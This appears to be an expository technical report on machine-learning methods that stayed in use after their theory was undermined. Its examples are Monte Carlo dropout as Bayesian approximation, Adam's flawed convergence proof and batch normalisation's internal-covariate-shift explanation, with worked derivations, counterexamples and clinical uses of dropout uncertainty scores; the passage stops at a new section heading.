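# Safety techniques that stayed in use after their theoretical justification failed

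## When has a technique's justification failed?

Researchers who propose a method for making a machine-learning system safer, or for showing that it is safe, usually give a theoretical reason why it should work. Sometimes other researchers later find that the reason is wrong, or applies less widely than users thought, and engineers keep using the method anyway. The main candidates are Monte Carlo dropout, which attaches an uncertainty score to a neural network's output; saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output; and the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point while developers train it on human preferences. This description fits some of them better than others.

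A radiotherapy tool published in 2026 was justified with a derivation that had been shown to be flawed more than seven years earlier. Before treating a prostate, clinicians need an outline of the gland and the organs around it, which software can now draw. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a second network that classifies each outline as acceptable or in need of revision. They run it 30 times on every scan slice, switching off random units in its final layers each time, and convert the average answer into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, the network's verdict can stand without review; if it is above, a clinician reviews it. The developers have so far tested the tool only on stored scans. To explain why the score measures the network's uncertainty,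 they cite a derivation in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), which shares an author with the original paper, showed that the quantity the derivation minimises is undefined.

### Rationale and track record

A technique's rationale is the theoretical reason to expect it to deliver a property, and its track record is its measured performance, whatever explains it. Yan and colleagues cite the rationale but set their threshold from the track record, so the following figures do not depend on the derivation. They ranked validation slices by uncertainty and found the score up to which the network still caught 98% of the outlines that needed revision. For the prostate, that score was 0.92, which a slice exceeds only when the average probability lies between about one third and two thirds. Among the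 test patients, 96.8% of prostate slices scored below this threshold, and the network caught 98.6% of the bad outlines among them. A much stricter threshold of 0.11 let no bad outline through and sent 33.9% of slices to a clinician.

The figures do depend on the test, which covered 31 patients from one hospital. Its bad outlines were good ones that the team had swollen, shrunk, shifted or roughened by about two pixels. The results don't cover damaged scans or unusual anatomy, so trusting the score there would depend on the rationale. Gal and Ghahramani motivated their method with inputs of this kind, far from the training data, which an ordinary network may classify with near-total confidence but a Bayesian one should mark as uncertain. If the rationale fails, the measured results still hold, but the reason for trusting the score beyond them is lost. Yan and colleagues propose recalibrating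 the threshold as new cases accumulate, which would address the same worry with a track record, but only once those cases are available.

Many useful methods never had a theoretical justification that could fail. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize with Ben Recht at the machine-learning conference NIPS, compared the field to alchemy because it relies on tricks that work but that few people understand. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts the speech. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. This seems a fair defence of methods with no theory, but it is weaker for a method that people adopted along with a proof, because they may have relied on the proof instead of testing the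 method.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt describe a related habit of excusing weak arguments when results are strong. They suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system working. Yan and colleagues did not need their explanation to choose a threshold.

### Networks, posteriors and KL divergence

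A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, its weights. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, bends it with a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training needs a loss $L$, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

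$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A language model is a neural network that converts a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word; drawing from those probabilities over and over produces new text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data or towards a particular goal.

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every possible setting, called the prior before seeing the data and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the data if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose nine out of ten coins are fair and the tenth lands heads 80% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips five heads in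 a row. The probability of this is 0.031 with a fair coin and 0.328 with the biased one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.031 = 0.028 and 0.1 × 0.328 = 0.033, so the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.033 / (0.028 + 0.033), or about 0.54. After five more heads it is 0.92.

People want a posterior for a neural network because it sharpens as evidence comes in. It would express epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and should shrink with more. But the rescaling step runs over every possible setting of the weights, and no computer can do this exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference instead picks a simpler family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior.

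"Closest" here normally means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over a set of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose $q$ gives two outcomes 50% each and $p$ gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping $q$ and $p$ gives 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is not symmetric, so anyone using it has to choose a direction. A KL penalty on a language model applies the same formula to the next-word probabilities of the model in training and the model it started from.

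The fraction divides by zero when $p$ gives zero probability to something that $q$ allows. Hron and colleagues found a version of this problem in the dropout derivation. Switching units on and off can produce only a finite set of weight settings, so all of $q$'s probability is on that set. The prior is a smooth bell curve, which gives any finite set of exact settings zero probability.

### Four ways for a rationale to fail

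These four categories are a working classification for this report and are not established in the literature. A technique can fall into more than one. The cases are well-documented ones, and a flaw in a proof is documented only if someone checks the proof, so they cannot show how often techniques stay in use after their justification fails.

A justification fails most clearly when its proof contains an error. The undefined divergence is one example, and another is Adam, a widely used rule for updating a model during training. Lipton and Steinhardt recall that the paper introducing Adam included a convergence theorem whose proof turned out to be incorrect. Writers on safety arguments call this kind of error an undercutting defeater, because it removes a reason to believe the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

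Adam also shows that a theorem can fail to cover a technique's intended use even if its proof is correct. The theorem concerned convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, but the paper was about training neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Similarly, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) traces dropout's Bayesian label to an equivalence that holds for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Nobody runs such a network, and Gal and Ghahramani had themselves cautioned that an older infinite-width result does not carry over easily to finite networks. The usual remedy is to limit the claim to cases that meet the assumption, but that may leave no cases of practical interest.

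A mismatch between theory and code is harder to spot, because each can be correct on its own. Gal and Ghahramani's equivalence requires dropout before every weight layer, but Yan and colleagues apply it only in the final, fully connected layers. *Calibrated Transformer Fusion for Dual-View Low-Energy CESM Classification*, on a system for reading mammograms, states that the two networks extracting features from the image contain no dropout. One could defend both designs as Bayesian inference over the last layers alone, but then the score omits any uncertainty about the features the earlier layers extracted. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, departs further from the theory by inserting dropout into networks after training. It cites the original derivation as its theoretical basis and supports the late insertion with an experiment in which late dropout did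 about as well as the ordinary kind. Only the experiment, which is evidence from track record, applies to the software as built.

Last, a justification can fail because the promised property doesn't appear when someone measures it. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a known curve after removing all the training points from its middle. Two standard Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty inside the gap. The dropout network's uncertainty was roughly the same everywhere, whether it was trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. These were toy networks with 32 units in each hidden layer, and the researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. A better proof would not help here, because the uncertainty score would still be flat where users need it to rise.

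Some justifications are too vague to fail in any of these ways. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalisation, a method for speeding up training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing changes in the distribution of a network's internal signals, but they never specified how to measure those changes. Other authors later presented this explanation as well known.

### Repair, replacement or carrying on

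Defenders of a failed rationale may repair it. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each isolated weight setting with a very narrow bell curve, and Gal later suggested dividing the whole weight space into a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches have the same limit, a well-defined objective that they named the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of the existing training method, so no code had to change. The repair is only partial because Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising the new objective yields a sensible approximation of the posterior, which is what someone reading an uncertainty score wants to know.

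A new rationale can also replace the old one, and it may be sound yet justify less. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) derives the same training loss from a different probability model, to avoid the arguments over variational inference. This derivation gives a reason to train with dropout, but it is less clear that it gives any reason to treat the spread of outputs as a measure of what the model doesn't know. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) offer a similar reinterpretation in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, observing that the pattern of units switched on and off comes from a prior and is not fitted to the data.

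A technique can also stay in use while papers keep repeating its old justification. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a teaching introduction, still presents dropout at prediction time as a proven way to approximate the Bayesian posterior. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports the flat uncertainty that Djupskås and colleagues found, but still calls the method a Bayesian baseline in the same passage.

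How much harm this does depends on what still relies on the old rationale. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, use what they call Bayesian Monte Carlo dropout to withhold doubtful readings of a breast-cancer marker. They switch off units at a rate of 70%, having found that lower rates caught fewer errors and that rates of 95% or more made the output close to random. On 412 test samples, their filter removed 30.4% of the wrong readings and 7.2% of the right ones. These results, including the roughly 70% of errors that got through, don't depend on the method being Bayesian. *CLIN-LLM*, which describes a language-model system for diagnosis and treatment, relies much more on the theory. Its stated justification for letting the dropout score decide which cases go to human review is that dropout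 approximates Bayesian inference and so captures the model's confidence on limited or unseen data.

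## What happened when the theory behind common training methods failed?

Adam and batch normalisation are two of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Engineers kept using both after other researchers overturned the theory behind them. Neither is a safety technique, so they give an idea of how much harm a failed theory does when nobody is relying on it for safety.

### Adam's convergence proof

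Plain gradient descent moves every weight by the same multiple of its gradient. Adam gives each weight its own step, which depends on how large that weight's recent gradients have been. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $g_t$ on a minibatch, a small sample of the training data, and updates two running averages before moving the weight $x$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

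$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. The full version also corrects for starting both averages at zero, but this correction only matters in the early steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so if every gradient were ten times larger, the weight would move just as far.

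Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, recommended 0.9 and 0.999 for the two settings and offered a proof that the method converges. In their framework a new loss function $f_t$ arrives at each step, much as each minibatch gives a slightly different loss, and the optimiser has to choose $x_t$ before seeing it. Its regret is the extra loss it suffers compared with $x^*$, the best single choice in hindsight:

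$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(x_t) - f_t(x^*)\right]$$

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" claimed that for convex losses with bounded gradients, and a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the regret $R(T)$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret $R(T)/T$ would fall to zero. The paper acknowledged that this analysis did not apply to neural networks and relied on experiments for those.

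*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) identified the mistake. The proof assumes that the effective learning rate, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never rises. This is true of gradient descent with shrinking steps, and of AdaGrad, an older method whose steps shrink as squared gradients accumulate. In Adam, the effect of a large gradient on $v_t$ fades over time, so the effective learning rate can rise again.

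Their counterexample has a single weight $x$ that can range from −1 to 1. The loss is $Cx$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two. With $C = 3$, three steps add up to $3x - x - x = x$, so the best point is −1. Set $\beta_1 = 0$, so that $m_t$ is just the latest gradient, and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, so that $v_t$ forgets almost at once. Adam soon settles into this cycle:

| Step in cycle | Gradient | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Move, in multiples of the step size |
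|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

Adam's net movement is +0.68, in the wrong direction. Plain gradient descent would move by −3, +1 and +1, so it would head toward −1. Adam shrinks the one large gradient by a factor of almost three and leaves the two small ones nearly unchanged, so it ends up at +1, the worst available point, with an average regret of about two thirds per step.

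Engineers don't set $\beta_2$ anywhere near 0.1, but the problem also occurs at ordinary settings. For any fixed pair with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, Reddi and colleagues constructed a convex problem on which the average regret does not converge to zero. The recommended pair, 0.9 and 0.999, meets that condition, since $\sqrt{0.999}$ is about 0.9995. In a simulation with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, where the gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, Adam again went to +1.

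They also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest $v_t$ so far, so the effective learning rate never rises. On small image-classification tasks it did as well as Adam or better. Tran and Le then found, in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019), that the proof for AMSGrad was also faulty because it treated unequal settings as equal, and they supplied a new one. Few engineers switched to AMSGrad, and the original claim about Adam stayed in use. *Adam Accumulation to Reduce Memory Footprints of both Activations and Gradients* (2023) adapts the 2014 proof to a memory-saving variant, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, still states that Adam's regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

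### Why Adam works despite the counterexample

The developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all set Adam's β1 and β2 to 0.9 and 0.95, which also lie inside the region where Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain this by noting that Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings before choosing a problem on which Adam fails, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it.

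In the worked example, raising $\beta_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping $C = 3$ reverses the drift, which becomes 0.44 step sizes per cycle towards −1. Any $\beta_2$ above about 0.47 is enough to reverse it. Making the method fail at 0.9 would need a new problem, and the problems become extreme as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. At the default of 0.999, the conditions in the 2018 proof require $C$ to exceed 40,000, which means one minibatch in 40,000 with a gradient 40,000 times larger than the rest.

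Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation, first in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) and then in the longer 2026 version. For a fixed problem, unmodified Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem and $\beta_1$ is below $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. The theorem does not require a convex loss. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) points out that the counterexample satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and that visiting the minibatches in random order does not prevent the failure. The threshold rises with the number of minibatches, so the theory implies that practitioners should raise $\beta_2$ when batches are small. On each of two image datasets, Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of settings. A high $\beta_2$ gave a low error with almost any $\beta_1$, while low values of both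 gave errors about 1.4 times as large.

This theorem is better than Adam's original one, which failed, but it guarantees only that Adam reaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the lowest point. If the minibatch gradients differ at that point, it guarantees only that Adam gets close. It also assumes that gradients change smoothly, which they don't in many neural networks. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) removed that assumption, but only by multiplying every step by a random number, which nobody does in practice. Its guaranteed error after $T$ steps shrinks as $1/T^{2/13}$. Halving that error takes about 90 times as many steps, which is too slow a rate to plan a training run around.

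The negative result has also become stronger. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) proved that for every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ there is a problem, with gradients no larger than 3, on which Adam's average regret does not vanish. This removes the condition $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and answers the most natural objection to the earlier result, that only extreme gradients could cause the failure. The proof extends to AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and to Muon, another optimiser. Adam also fails in a version of the problem where the gradients arrive at random. Heilman and Mohanty also found gaps in Zhang and colleagues' proof that Adam can diverge at low settings, though they consider the gaps fixable.

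They still choose the settings before the problem, however, so their result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem. The failure is also tiny at realistic settings. Their problem repeats the slopes $2+\delta$, −1 and −1, and Adam drifts the wrong way only if $\delta$ is small enough. For settings of 0.9 and 0.95, their formulas limit $\delta$ to about 0.0027. Adam still finishes at the worst point, but that point is barely worse than the best, so the average regret is less than 0.002 per step.

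### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation adds a step inside the network. For each unit, it takes the values $x$ that the unit produces across a minibatch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalisation where that helps. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported that an image classifier with this normalisation reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

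They attributed the gain to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer takes its input from earlier layers, which change with every training step, so it has to keep adapting as the distribution of its inputs changes. Holding the mean and variance fixed should steady the inputs and speed up learning. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised this explanation for giving no way to measure the shift.

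Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by making the inputs to each layer more stable. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation step. The noise had a new mean and spread at every training step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in the network without normalisation. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one, and both trained much better than the one without normalisation.

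So the benefit does not depend on steady inputs, at least in this network. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the same noise kept the plain network from training at all. This comparison is harder to interpret, because each later normalisation step rescales its own inputs and may remove part of the injected shift before it spreads.

Mean and variance might be the wrong measures of the shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. A 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions showed almost no shift without batch normalisation. Adding it made the gradients before and after the update nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

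Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. If the gradient changes only gradually along the path of a step, it remains a good guide for longer, and training can take larger steps. Early in training they found gradients to be more predictable by a factor approaching 100. They also proved a bound for a single normalised layer. If $L$ is the loss without normalisation, $\hat{L}$ the loss with it, $y_j$ the outputs of unit $j$ over a minibatch of $m$ examples, and $\hat{y}_j$ the same outputs after normalisation, then

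$$\|\nabla_{y_j}\hat{L}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\|\nabla_{y_j}L\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1},\nabla_{y_j}L\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle\nabla_{y_j}L,\hat{y}_j\rangle^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms are never negative, so the gradient cannot grow as long as $\gamma$ is no larger than $\sigma_j$. If $\gamma$ is much larger, the bound no longer rules out growth. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, accordingly says that the smoothing happens in certain situations.

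Other ways of normalising also support the smoothing explanation. They shifted the distributions more than no normalisation did, but smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalisation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, attributing at least part of the benefit to normalisation separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each at its own rate. The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for either new one.

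### The alchemy dispute

Rahimi used batch normalisation as an example in his 2017 speech comparing machine learning to alchemy. He and Recht had nothing against the method, and Rahimi had planned to say on stage that it works amazingly well, but he was nervous and forgot. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they meant controlled experiments more than theorems, and that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. Santurkar and colleagues, who thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft, later ran much the kind of experiment the two had asked for.

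Their best argument is that good results can mislead, because engineers adjust a network's design until Adam or a similar optimiser can train it. Good results with Adam therefore come partly from choosing networks that suit it. An optimiser that reduces the training error faster may do worse on new data because the network wasn't designed around it. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi also complains that newcomers see whole systems that work as if by magic, when they need simple experiments and simple theorems to learn from.

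LeCun had historical precedents, since the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. In his own field, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite good results, and he blamed this on the demand for guarantees of convergence, which the networks lacked.

Adam's history supports LeCun's side, since engineers who dropped it in 2018 would have given up a good method because of a counterexample that tuning can avoid. The history of batch normalisation supports Rahimi and Recht, because for three years researchers repeated an explanation that a fairly simple experiment then undermined. The two sides also disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests, since Rahimi agreed that trial and error speeds the field up and fixes immediate problems.

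With all of LeCun's examples, such as the steam engine, anyone could see whether the invention worked. Windows on Theory instead compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis. Someone using a weak cipher then might not notice the weakness, because a message looks equally scrambled whether or not an enemy can read it.

Training a network is more like running the steam engine, because engineers can watch the loss fall and then count the errors on examples they held back. One of the failures in Rahimi's talk was easy to notice because a software bug had rounded $\beta_2$ up to exactly 1, which made Adam divide by zero. Engineers cannot measure whether a lower loss was possible, which is what Adam's convergence theorem was about. But they mostly need to know which of two methods works better, and they can find out by running both. Santurkar and colleagues'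 classifier, for example, got 83% of its test images right with batch normalisation and 80% without. A clinician who sees a low uncertainty score on an unusual scan has no such test, because nobody yet knows the right answer for that scan.

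## Is Monte Carlo dropout an approximation to Bayesian inference?

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior only in a weak sense. Dropout training selects one distribution from a restricted family, using a rule close to that of variational inference. But the best distribution in that family can be far from the posterior, even for a model with a single weight. The uncertainty score that a clinician reads may well come from MC dropout, and the theoretical reason for trusting that score on an unusual scan is that MC dropout approximates the posterior.

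### Dropout in training and in prediction

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. For each training example, the software multiplies the output of every unit in the chosen layers by a random number, which is 1 with keep probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A 0 switches the unit off. The software computes the gradients on this thinned network, then draws new numbers for the next example. Since any unit may be missing, the others cannot depend on it too closely. Engineers usually add weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero.

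For ordinary predictions, engineers turn dropout off and multiply the weights by $p$, so that each layer receives roughly the input it received on average in training. The same input then always gives the same output. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on instead. The software runs the same input through the network $T$ times with fresh draws, giving outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$, and computes

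$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \hat\mu^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The mean $\hat\mu$ is the prediction and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is its uncertainty. If five passes return 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, the prediction is 3.0 and the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.26. The last term, $1/\tau$, is the variance of the measurement noise, which would remain even if the weights were known exactly. The rest of the variance is supposed to be epistemic uncertainty. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

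### Gal and Ghahramani's derivation

Gal and Ghahramani stated their result for deep Gaussian processes, which are layered probability distributions over functions. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) restates it directly for neural networks with random weights, which shortens the argument.

Let $W$ stand for all the weights and $D$ for the training data. Variational inference looks for the distribution $q(W)$ with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior $p(W \mid D)$. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it includes the rescaling factor from Bayes' rule. That factor doesn't depend on $q$, however, so leaving it out gives an objective with the same minimum:

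$$-\int q(W)\,\log p(D \mid W)\,dW \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

The first term is low when the weights with high probability under $q$ fit the data well. The second grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p(W)$.

The next step is to choose a family for $q$. Switching off unit $k$ has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights, $m_k$, to zero, so the network in effect uses $z_k m_k$, where $z_k$ is the unit's random 0 or 1. Each pattern of zeros and ones therefore corresponds to one setting of $W$, and the random draws define a distribution over those settings, which Gal and Ghahramani took as $q$. Training adjusts the $m_k$, while the engineer fixes $p$ in advance.

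The integral is an average over all these patterns. Dropout training already draws one pattern for each training example, which gives an unbiased estimate of the integral. If the measurements have Gaussian noise with variance $1/\tau$, the negative log probability of an observation is $\tau/2$ times the squared error, plus a constant. So the first term is the usual training loss, rescaled.

The second term supplies the weight decay. Suppose that the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$. The KL divergence then contains the average squared size of the weights under $q$, multiplied by $l^2/2$. Since the list of weights is $m_k$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, its average squared size is $p\|m_k\|^2$. Dividing everything by $\tau$ and by the number of examples $N$ gives

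$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac12\|y_n-\hat y_n\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_k \|m_k\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}.$$

This is the loss that engineers minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani concluded that those engineers had already been doing variational inference, and that leaving dropout on for prediction draws samples from the approximate posterior. The formula for $\lambda$ also gives the noise term, $\tau = p\,l^2/(2N\lambda)$.

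The derivation leaves out the rest of the KL divergence. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani replaced the two exact values, $m_k$ and zero, with bell curves of width $\sigma$ centered on them. The divergence then includes a multiple of $-\log\sigma^2$, which tends to infinity as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. They acknowledged this and proposed stopping at a width so small that a computer treats it as zero. At a width of $10^{-33}$, $\log\sigma$ is about −76, which is constant and so has no effect on the gradients.

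### Why the spread may not shrink with more data

The ICML conference accepted the paper. One of the three reviewers praised it but pointed out that Ian Osband and colleagues had been unable to get effective uncertainty estimates from dropout. Osband explained the problem in a workshop paper later in 2016. A model with one weight is enough to show it.

Suppose the true weight is 2 and the input is always 1, so each observation is 2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, which favours no value, the exact posterior after $n$ observations is a bell curve centred on their average $\bar y$, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

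Now fit the same model using dropout with a keep probability of 0.9. The output is $m$ on 90% of passes and 0 on the others. A flat prior means no weight decay, so training only has to minimise the expected squared error, which depends on $m$ through

$$p\,m^2 - 2p\,m\,\bar y.$$

The minimum is at $m = \bar y$, or about 2. The outputs have a mean of $pm = 1.8$ and a standard deviation of $m\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and neither formula contains $n$.

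| Observations | Exact posterior: mean | Exact posterior: standard deviation | MC dropout: mean | MC dropout: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In the table, the observations average exactly 2. After 10,000 observations, dropout still gives a 10% probability to a weight of 0, which is 200 standard deviations from the centre of the posterior.

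The example is the simplest case of the analysis in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020), which corrected and extended Osband's. They showed that for a linear network of any size, dropout's spread depends on the keep probability, the number of weights and the average output, but not on the number of observations or how noisy they are. The spread grows in proportion to the output, so if the true weight were 4, dropout's standard deviation would double to 1.2 while the posterior's stayed the same.

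Verdoja and Kyrki then trained a network of 500 weights on two datasets that both averaged 10, one with ten times the noise of the other. With 20% of the units dropped, their formula gives a variance of 0.050 for both, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076. In a larger, nonlinear network, the spread again depended on the drop rate and the size of the output. The spread vanished when they added a bias, a constant that dropout doesn't affect, to the last layer and trained on noisy data with the same average everywhere. The network learned to produce its whole output from the bias, and its other weights went to zero, so every pass gave the same output despite the noise in the data.

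Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for networks of any design, duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises an average over the examples, which the duplicates do not change. Under Bayes' rule, the copies would count as new evidence and narrow the posterior.

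They admit that this lemma is somewhat contrived, and it also assumes fixed weight decay. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that Gal's theory requires weaker weight decay as the dataset grows, as the formula for $\lambda$ shows, so an engineer who followed the theory would get somewhat different weights after duplicating the data. Correcting the weight decay does not fix the one-weight example. With a standard normal prior, $m$ becomes $n\bar y/(n+1)$, so dropout's standard deviation rises from 0.55 at 10 observations to 0.60 at 10,000.

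### The undefined divergence and its repair

Hron and colleagues pointed out that the KL divergence is undefined when $q$ consists of isolated points. The narrow bell curves in the appendix are one way to make it finite, but its value then depends on the arbitrary width $\sigma$.

Hron and colleagues' repair, the quasi-KL divergence, works because the part of the KL divergence that goes to infinity as $\sigma$ shrinks is the same for every choice of $m_k$. Subtracting it leaves an objective that ranks the possible $m_k$ in the same order as the dropout loss. Their proof also drops an awkward assumption from Gal's earlier argument, that the sum of the squared weights in each list grows without limit as the list gets longer. Engineers normally scale the initial weights to prevent this.

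The repaired objective, the quasi-KL divergence, is less informative than an ordinary KL divergence. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so a low value means a close match. The minimum of the quasi-KL divergence depends on how high the posterior density is at the chosen points, so a low value does not by itself show a close match.

It also makes the prior harder to choose. Variational inference normally gives a lower bound on the probability of the data under a model, which statisticians use to compare priors. Hron and colleagues warn that the bound from the quasi-KL divergence may favour whichever priors best suit the dropout family. They suggest this is why engineers usually have to choose the prior's settings by testing on held-out data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports a more extreme problem with the original version.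 If $\sigma$ is fixed at a tiny value, choosing the prior by maximising the bound can produce a network that predicts the average whatever the input.

Hron and colleagues found some evidence that the quasi-KL divergence is a reasonable objective. When they used it to find the best flat approximation to a multidimensional bell curve, they got principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. This is a sensible result on a simple problem, but it doesn't carry over to the posterior of a neural network.

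Papers still cite the equivalence with a condition attached. The review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) says that the dropout loss equals the variational loss when the prior satisfies the "KL condition", which requires the divergence from the prior to have the same gradients as weight decay. Hron and colleagues had warned that the argument may become circular if one simply defines the objective to make the condition hold. Their own limit satisfies the condition without defining the objective this way, so the review's statement is defensible as a claim about gradients.

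### Gaussian dropout has a different problem

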